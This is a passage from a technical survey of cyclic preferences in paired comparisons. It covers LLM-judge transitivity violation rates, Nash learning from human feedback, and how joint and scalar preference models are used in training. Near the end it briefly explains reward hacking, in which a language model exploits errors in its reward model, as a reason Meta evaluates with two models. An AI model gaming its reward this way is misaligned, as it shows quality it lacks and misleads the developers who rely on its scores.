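A cyclic share above the noise level doesn't establish that any majorities form a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) also draws this distinction. For example, unusually decisive votes between related chatbots would add to the share without creating a cycle. Xing's test is good evidence that one score per chatbot can't exactly reproduce the pooled votes, but it doesn't estimate how often people's preferences among answers to one prompt form a cycle.

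Large amounts of intransitivity seem to be uncommon in other kinds of data, and *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes them as empirically rare in pairwise competitions. The paper fits models that allow cycles to elections and joke ratings, but this data began as rankings, so any cycles in it come from disagreement between people.

### How often language models' judgments form cycles

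Language models often supply preference labels in place of people, and having them compare every pair is cheap. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two OpenAI models violated transitivity when judging answers to AlpacaEval instructions. Jahan and colleagues tested three models on long answers to questions, and Tripathi and colleagues tested two on answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on summaries.

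| Material | Judge | Rate of violations |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval answers | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| AlpacaEval answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Long answers to questions | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Long answers to questions | Llama-4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Long answers to questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |
| UltraFeedback answers | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| UltraFeedback answers | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
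| Summaries | Four judges | 0.8% to 4.1% |

These judges are at least a generation behind the best current models. The rates are also hard to compare because the studies counted differently. For instance, Jahan and colleagues class a triple as untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, since the third then can't complete a cycle. If they left such triples out of the total, a judge choosing at random would have a cycle rate of at least 33% instead of 25%.

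GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate is close to the 25% expected from coin flips because its verdicts often depended on the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one of the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. Its cycle rate was highest, at 8.5%, when all three answers came from chatbots of similar ability, which would make sense if many of its cycles were mistakes on close comparisons.

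Order effects don't explain all of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, because some remained when none of the three verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. A result from Tripathi and colleagues fits this idea. Their Llama judges' cycle rates were 10.8% and 7.6% overall, but were lower, at 8.5% and 6.0%, for instruction following, where there is less room to switch criteria.

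The rate of cycles also depends on how researchers ask for a verdict. Xu and colleagues found that having the judge reason before answering reduced order effects but increased cycles, and that allowing ties increased both. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a rate of only 2.0% for GPT-4o when the model gave no reasoning and the researchers averaged over its probabilities for each point on a five-point scale. Averaging probably helps because it keeps slight preferences that a single verdict would round up to a win or down to a tie.

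A low average rate of cycles can hide a few prompts with many. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, each document has eight summaries, which form 56 triples. No judge produced cycles in more than 4.1% of triples overall, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For one document, the model Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%).

A formula in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) helps to put that number in context. If answer i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples is

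$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all triples. A triple without a cycle has exactly one answer that beats the other two, and an answer with s wins does this in s(s−1)/2 triples, so the second term counts the triples without cycles. The second term is smallest, and the number of cycles largest, when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. With eight answers, four have four wins and four have three, which gives 56 − (4 × 6 + 4 × 3) = 20 cycles. Mistral Small's 17 cycles are close to this maximum and slightly above the 14 expected from coin flips, so its verdicts on that document were practically useless for ranking the summaries.

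Averaging also tends to remove cycles among answers. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots. The results still deviated slightly from additivity, because GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even against each other but won 72% and 68% of their comparisons with Claude 3 Opus.

Yu and colleagues report a much larger figure, 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group, meaning a set in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any answer to any other. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that the last one beats the first. All seven then belong to one cyclic group, so the rate is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triples form a cycle.

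### Do the cycles carry information?

*ELSPR* treats cycles in a judge's labels as a sign of bad data. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 chatbots to the same questions, in both orders, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. They then found the groups of answers that formed cycles, ranked the answers in each group by their number of wins, and discarded the judgments that conflicted with this ranking. This removed about a fifth of the data.

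In a later version of the paper, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the discarded and remaining judgments with human ones.

| | Discarded comparisons | Kept comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between human annotators | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| Agreement between the judge and people | 51.2% | 80.6% |

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the 34.4% presumably counts ties or requires more than two people to agree. The difference between the columns is more informative than the absolute percentages. The judgments that broke transitivity were mostly ones where people disagreed and the judge predicted their choices poorly. If the judge's cycles reflected a strong preference that people share, it should have agreed with them more often.

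This is fairly strong evidence that most of Qwen2.5-Max's cycles are errors on close comparisons. It is weaker evidence about human cycles, for two reasons. First, disagreement between people can produce a Condorcet cycle even when each person has clear preferences. In the example with three annotators, each majority is two to one, so any two annotators agree on only a third of the pairs. Second, the filter selects close comparisons, since cyclic groups usually contain answers of similar quality. A fairer test would compare the discarded judgments with kept ones on equally close pairs.

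Yu and colleagues also trained new judges on the full and the filtered data. Filtering reduced the average share of answers in cyclic groups from 64.3% to 50.5%, and agreement with human majorities rose slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. In a separate check, removing a random fifth of the data gave results similar to training on all of it. The filtering therefore seems to have lost nothing useful, but this test could not have detected the loss of real cycles in human preferences, because its human labels came from AlpacaEval and covered only two answers per question.

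*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that human inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators gave ratings rather than comparisons, so these results don't directly measure cycles, but they are a reason to doubt the chance calculation's assumption that errors are independent. A systematic error, such as always favoring longer answers when the topic is unfamiliar, could repeatedly produce a cycle that doesn't match what people would prefer on reflection.

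### A study that would settle the question

To separate cyclic preferences from noise, researchers would have to show people every pair among several answers to one prompt, then show the same people the same pairs again. Six answers form 15 pairs, so two sessions would take 30 judgments per person for each prompt and let researchers check 20 triples for cycles. The second session should come days later, with the order of the answers shuffled, so that people can't repeat a cycle just by remembering their choices or favoring one side of the screen.

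Repeating single pairs would not be enough to show whether someone's preferences form a cycle. If one person has a fixed order of three answers, another has cyclic preferences, and both pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time on each pair, they would be equally consistent on average when a pair is repeated.

| | Fixed order | Cyclic preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice when one pair is repeated | 68% | 68% |
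| Cycle in the first session | 16% | 52% |
| Same cycle in the second session, if one appeared in the first | 11% | 50% |

Both people are equally consistent on single pairs, but a real cycle returns about half the time, while one caused by noise rarely does. This difference matters most if real cycles are uncommon. If 5% of triples were truly cyclic, the rate of cycles in the first session would rise only from 16% to 18%, which is hard to distinguish from slightly more noise, but the share of cycles that return would rise from 11% to 17%.

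The same votes could also reveal cycles in the group's majorities, but detecting these takes more people. With 100 votes on a pair, a 60% majority is just distinguishable from an even split, while a 55% majority takes about 400 votes. All three majorities in a cycle have to be distinguishable in this way. Searching 20 triples for each prompt will also turn up some false cycles, so researchers should use the first session to find candidates and the second to check them.

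Several studies already have parts of this design. Participants in *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024) compared positions for labels on maps, and the researchers counted each person's cycles and compared the total with the number expected from random choices. Random choice is too easy a standard because a person with a fixed order and 80% accuracy would produce cycles in 16% of triples, which is still fewer than random choice would produce. A better standard is a simulated judge who has a fixed order and is as consistent on repeated pairs as the real judge.

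HUMAINE, the survey company Prolific's study of how the public judges chatbots, can't show whether anyone's preferences form a cycle, because participants compare only two chatbots at a time on topics they choose. To test for a cycle, the study would need each participant to compare at least three chatbots on the same topic, with a separate vote on each pair. *The State of HUMAINE* reports that the best models for predicting people's choices are right only about 66% of the time, and Prolific can't yet tell whether the remaining choices reflect stable preferences or inconsistency. Prolific plans to have people repeat comparisons, which would help answer that question but would not test for cycles.

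## What happens to the extra information when the model is used?

When a developer uses a joint pairwise model to predict votes on pairs of answers, the predictions can use everything the model has learned about cycles. Most developers use the model for something else, such as training a language model or choosing among its answers, and they usually convert the comparisons into one score per answer. Scores can't form a cycle, so this conversion loses the information about cycles.

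### Win rates give each answer one number

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A simple way to score the answers is by their win rate against a fixed set of opponents. If a, b and c are the shares of A, B and C among the opponents, and an answer ties with itself, A's win rate is

$$0.5a + 0.7b + 0.3c = 0.5 + 0.2\,(b - c)$$

A beats B and loses to C, so it does well when B is common and C is rare. The formulas for B and C follow the same pattern.

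| Answer | Win rate against 50% A, 30% B, 20% C | Win rate against 20% A, 50% B, 30% C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 54% |
| B | 44% | 52% |
| C | 54% | 44% |

C leads against the first set of opponents but comes last against the second, where A leads. Each column is an ordinary ranking, even though the underlying preferences form a cycle.

A scalar reward model could have produced either column. Munos and colleagues prove that if both answers in every training pair come from the same mix, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards reproduce each answer's win rate against that mix exactly, even when preferences are cyclic. For the first mix, the rewards are about 0.08 for A, −0.24 for B and 0.16 for C. These rewards give the wrong win probability for every pair. For example, they predict that C beats B 60% of the time, when it loses 70% of the time. But the errors cancel when averaged over the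 mix, giving the correct win rates of 52% for A, 44% for B and 54% for C.

The joint model has an advantage when the opponents change. Against the second mix, the same rewards predict a 55% win rate for C, but the true rate is 44%. A joint model can compute the new win rates without new labels. Munos and colleagues expect this to help developers who alternate between training a language model and collecting more data, because the language model's answers change each time. They add that when data is limited, a joint model's accuracy also depends on where its training pairs came from.

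Training with an embedding preference model involves a similar average. Zhang and colleagues sample several answers to a prompt and average each answer's log-odds against all the others. Training then makes the answers with high averages more likely. This average is exactly the score-like part from the earlier two-part split of a table, applied to the sampled answers, because the cyclic part cancels.

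If the sample contains A, B and C once each, all three average zero, so training favors none of them. If A appears twice, C averages 0.21 and B averages −0.21, because C beats the most common answer and B loses to it. The cycle affects training only through the mix of answers in the sample.

Repeating this process can make a language model cycle through the same answers. If it mostly answers A, training makes C more common. Once C is common, B has the best win rate. Once B is common, A does, and then C again.

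### Looking for a policy that no opponent beats

Munos and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call Nash learning from human feedback. They treat a language model as a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each possible answer, and look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here π is the policy that the developer trains, and π′ is whichever opponent does best against it. No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, since the opponent could be an exact copy. A theorem by John von Neumann shows that at least one policy guarantees 50%. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

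In the 70% cycle, a policy that always answers A wins only 30% of the time against an opponent that always answers C. To find a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time, let a, b and c now be the probabilities that the policy answers A, B and C. An opponent that always answers A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.2(b − c), so b must not exceed c. Similarly, c must not exceed a if the opponent always answers B, and a must not exceed b if the opponent always answers C. All three conditions hold only if each probability is one third, and this policy wins half the time against every opponent.

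The Nash policy's probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people, each of which cares about only one pair of answers and splits evenly on the other two. Suppose 35% of people always prefer A to B, 35% always prefer B to C, and 30% always prefer C to A. The majorities are then 67.5% for A over B, 67.5% for B over C, and 65% for C over A. The Nash policy answers A 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35%.

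A scalar model trained on evenly mixed pairs gives A the highest reward, so a policy that maximizes reward always answers A. If the group sizes change to 32%, 32% and 36%, C gets the highest reward and the policy always answers C. The Nash policy only moves to 32%, 36% and 32%. Real RLHF is less abrupt because its KL divergence penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps some probability on other answers.

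### When one answer beats all the others

If one answer beats every other answer, the Nash policy always gives that answer. No opposing policy can then win more than half the time, and any policy that sometimes gives a different answer loses to the Nash policy.

Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is a single answer only when that answer beats all the others. So if there are no ties and the KL penalty is close to zero, the solution is a mixture exactly when no such answer exists. A cycle among some of the answers doesn't guarantee a mixture. In their example with four answers, three form a cycle, but the fourth beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

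They also prove that if each annotator's ranking comes from a Luce model with weights within fixed limits, an answer that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, the probability that such an answer exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n answers, so four times as many answers would roughly halve it. They take this as a sign that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences.

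Like their theorem on cycles, this theorem is limited to small panels. In an unlimited population that follows the Luce model, the answer with the largest weight beats all the others, and the Nash policy gives only that answer. The four-answer example also shows how little protection a minority may get. In each comparison with the fourth answer, almost half of people prefer the other one, but the policy always gives the fourth.

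The Nash goal can change which answer wins even when preferences contain no cycles. In Xing's reversal example, A beats both other answers, but Bradley-Terry training ranks B first. Ranking answers by a joint model's average win rates against an even mix of answers would also put B first. Using the same joint model with the Nash goal would lead to A.

### Rewards and win rates can disagree under Bradley-Terry

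Munos and colleagues show that maximizing reward and maximizing the probability of winning can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a weak answer has a reward of 0, a decent one 0.69 and an excellent one 2.20. The excellent answer beats the weak one 90% of the time and the decent one 82% of the time, so a developer free to choose any of the three would always pick it.

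Suppose the language model can't produce the excellent answer without producing the weak one twice as often. One policy gives the excellent answer a third of the time and the weak one the rest of the time, and another always gives the decent answer.

| Policy | Average reward | Win rate against the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent 1/3, weak 2/3 | 0.73 | 49.5% |
| Always decent | 0.69 | 50.5% |

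The first policy has the higher average reward, but the second wins more often. This is because average reward includes the whole gap between excellent and decent answers, while a win probability can't exceed 100%, however good an answer is. Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty has a similar effect to the restriction in the example if the starting model gives the weak answer twice as often as the excellent one.

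A developer could apply σ to differences in scalar reward and train on the resulting probabilities, so this isn't an argument for joint models. An expressive preference model also doesn't automatically lead to the second policy. Zhang and colleagues train on average log-odds, and by that measure the first policy scores 0.04 higher.

### Choosing the opponent in practice

To approximate the Nash solution for a real language model, Munos and colleagues generate two answers to each prompt, one from the policy in training and one from an opponent. The joint model estimates the probability that the first answer is better. If that probability is above 50%, the update makes the first answer more likely, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. Each update still uses one number per answer, but the opponent can change during training.

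The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. With no weight on the starting model, the policy plays against itself, and with all the weight on it, the policy plays against a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues prove that for a small set of answers, an idealized version of this algorithm converges to the Nash solution with a KL penalty. The final policy in that version converges, so it isn't necessary to store and average earlier policies.

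The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large, a bigger language model, as the judge. Each win rate in the table comes from 2,000 comparisons and is accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points.

| Training method | Weight on starting model | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against scalar RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward (RLHF) | – | 99.0% | – |
| Joint model, against itself | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
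| Joint model, against a blend | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Joint model, against a blend | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Joint model, against a blend | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Joint model, against starting model | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policies in the last five rows were trained with the same joint model and the same penalty, but their win rates against scalar RLHF range from 14.8% to 59.8%. The choice of training opponent therefore mattered far more than having a joint model. The policy trained against the fixed starting model did worst, even when evaluated against that same model, and Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit errors in the joint model.

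The table also shows why a model's win rate against one opponent is a poor guide to how it will do against others. Scalar RLHF has the highest win rate against the starting model, yet it loses to the best blend in a direct comparison.

Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was not meant to show that either method is superior. The joint model was about 78% accurate on held-out human judgments, against 76% for the scalar model. The researchers tuned the penalty separately for the two methods. They also tried several blends, so the best result may be partly luck. The full results contain a cycle among three policies, but each beats the next by only about one percentage point, which is within the sampling error.

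### Training with embedding models

Zhang and colleagues used their General Preference Model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds. They compared the preference model with a scalar model under two training algorithms. SPPO, an existing method, uses an answer's average probability of winning, while their own method, GPO, uses its average log-odds of winning.

They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. Because such judges tend to favor long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if answer length had no effect. The table shows how the third-round results changed when the General Preference Model replaced the scalar model.

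| Preference model size and algorithm | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | +3.5 points | −4.0 points | +17% |
| 2B, GPO | +4.1 points | −4.5 points | +20% |
| 8B, SPPO | +0.7 points | −3.1 points | +22% |
| 8B, GPO | +3.0 points | −1.4 points | +65% |

In all 12 comparisons across the three rounds, the General Preference Model gave a higher raw win rate and longer answers, but it gave a higher length-controlled win rate in only two. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a fuller answer can be better. Still, the higher raw win rate is weak evidence of better answers, because the gain mostly disappears under the measure designed to remove the judge's bias toward longer answers.

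*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* ran a similar experiment that included its hybrid of a scalar reward and vectors. It also tested a version of SPPO that changes the weights of the two parts from round to round. The table gives results after three rounds, as length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Preference model and algorithm | AlpacaEval, 2B | Arena-Hard, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
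|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.3% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.0% | 43.6% | 40.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8% | 46.8% | 41.9% | 44.7% |

With 2-billion-parameter preference models, the hybrid beats the scalar model on both tests, with only slightly longer answers. With 8 billion parameters and the same algorithm, it leads by 0.06 points on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the 8-billion-parameter hybrid with changing weights scored 7.86 out of 10, below the scalar model's 7.99 and the language model's 8.07 before this training.

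### Did cycles cause the gains?

None of these three papers shows that representing cycles, rather than predicting preferences more accurately, made the trained language models better. The hybrid's best results even point away from cycles. With changing weights, the score in round t is

$$s_t = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\right)s_{\text{scalar}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\right)s_{\text{vectors}}$$

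In the first round, the scalar part counts double and the vectors, the only part that can represent a cycle, have zero weight. Their weight rises to only 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. After the first round, this version already outscored the equally weighted hybrid on length-controlled AlpacaEval at both sizes, by 0.6 and 1.3 points.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also tried the reverse schedule at 8 billion parameters, with the scalar part at zero and the vectors at double weight in the first round. The final length-controlled win rate was 38.7%, compared with 40.6% for equal weights and 41.9% for the original schedule. The paper's explanation is that a model should learn general quality before finer, cyclic preferences. But the vectors may instead be a noisier signal. A run using only the scalar part of the hybrid in all three rounds would help separate these explanations.

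Differences in accuracy could explain some of the gains. The next table compares each model's lead over the scalar model on RewardBench 2 with its lead after policy training with ordinary SPPO.

| Preference model | Lead in accuracy | Lead in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| General Preference Model, 2B | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |
| Hybrid, 2B | +1.2 points | +2.9 points |
| General Preference Model, 8B | −0.4 points | +0.6 points |
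| Hybrid, 8B | +0.6 points | +0.1 points |

The row with the largest gain in accuracy also has the largest gain in win rate, but the other three rows show no clear pattern, and four results are too few to tell whether the two gains are related.

The scalar model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have been a weak baseline. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained the 2-billion-parameter models and tested them on the original RewardBench, the scalar model scored 79.8%, up from 74.9%, and the two-dimensional General Preference Model's lead over it fell from 5.5 points to 1.2.

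AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each measure a win rate against one fixed opponent, so they can't test whether a policy is hard for other opponents to beat, which is the main benefit Nash learning is supposed to provide. Munos and colleagues compared every pair of policies, which is a better test of this.

A more direct test would remove the cyclic part of a trained expressive model's preferences and leave the score-like part unchanged. Researchers could then use the Nash goal to train one policy with the original model and another with the modified one, and have people compare the two policies' outputs. Because both versions come from the same model, the difference would depend much less on how well each preference model trained.

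### Scalar rewards for training, both models for evaluation

Meta built a scalar model and a joint model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). It uses the scalar model's scores to guide reinforcement learning. It calculates win rates with both models to check whether a new version of the chatbot beats the old one.

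On pairs where three annotators agreed, the joint model was right 72.1% to 72.9% of the time, depending on the training labels, compared with 70.6% to 71.0% for the scalar model. Meta still trains its chatbots with the scalar model.

Nie and colleagues use both a scalar reward model and a joint pairwise preference model for evaluation to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. A chatbot trained on scalar rewards may score well on those rewards without being better, and a second model may not share the first one's errors. But the two models learn from the same preference data, so they probably share some errors.

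Reward models can be misleading. One trained on user conversations preferred a chatbot's twelfth version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in a live test a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The warning sign was that another reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred the new version only 43.7% of the time. A difference in training data exposed the problem, not a difference between scalar and joint models.

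This division of labor also saves compute. During reinforcement learning, Meta generates several answers to each prompt and must score each one, so comparing every pair with a joint model would take a lot of computation. Meta also builds training data by generating several candidates and keeping the best one if its reward exceeds a threshold. A joint model can't apply such a threshold unless the developer first chooses answers to compare the candidates against.

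Evaluation needs far fewer comparisons, because each prompt has only one answer from the new version and one from the old. Using the more accurate joint model therefore adds little computation.

Developers can also limit the computation a joint model requires during training. Munos and colleagues' method compares each new answer with a single answer from the opponent, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of answers. This makes the signal noisier, since an answer's result depends partly on which opposing answer it is compared with.
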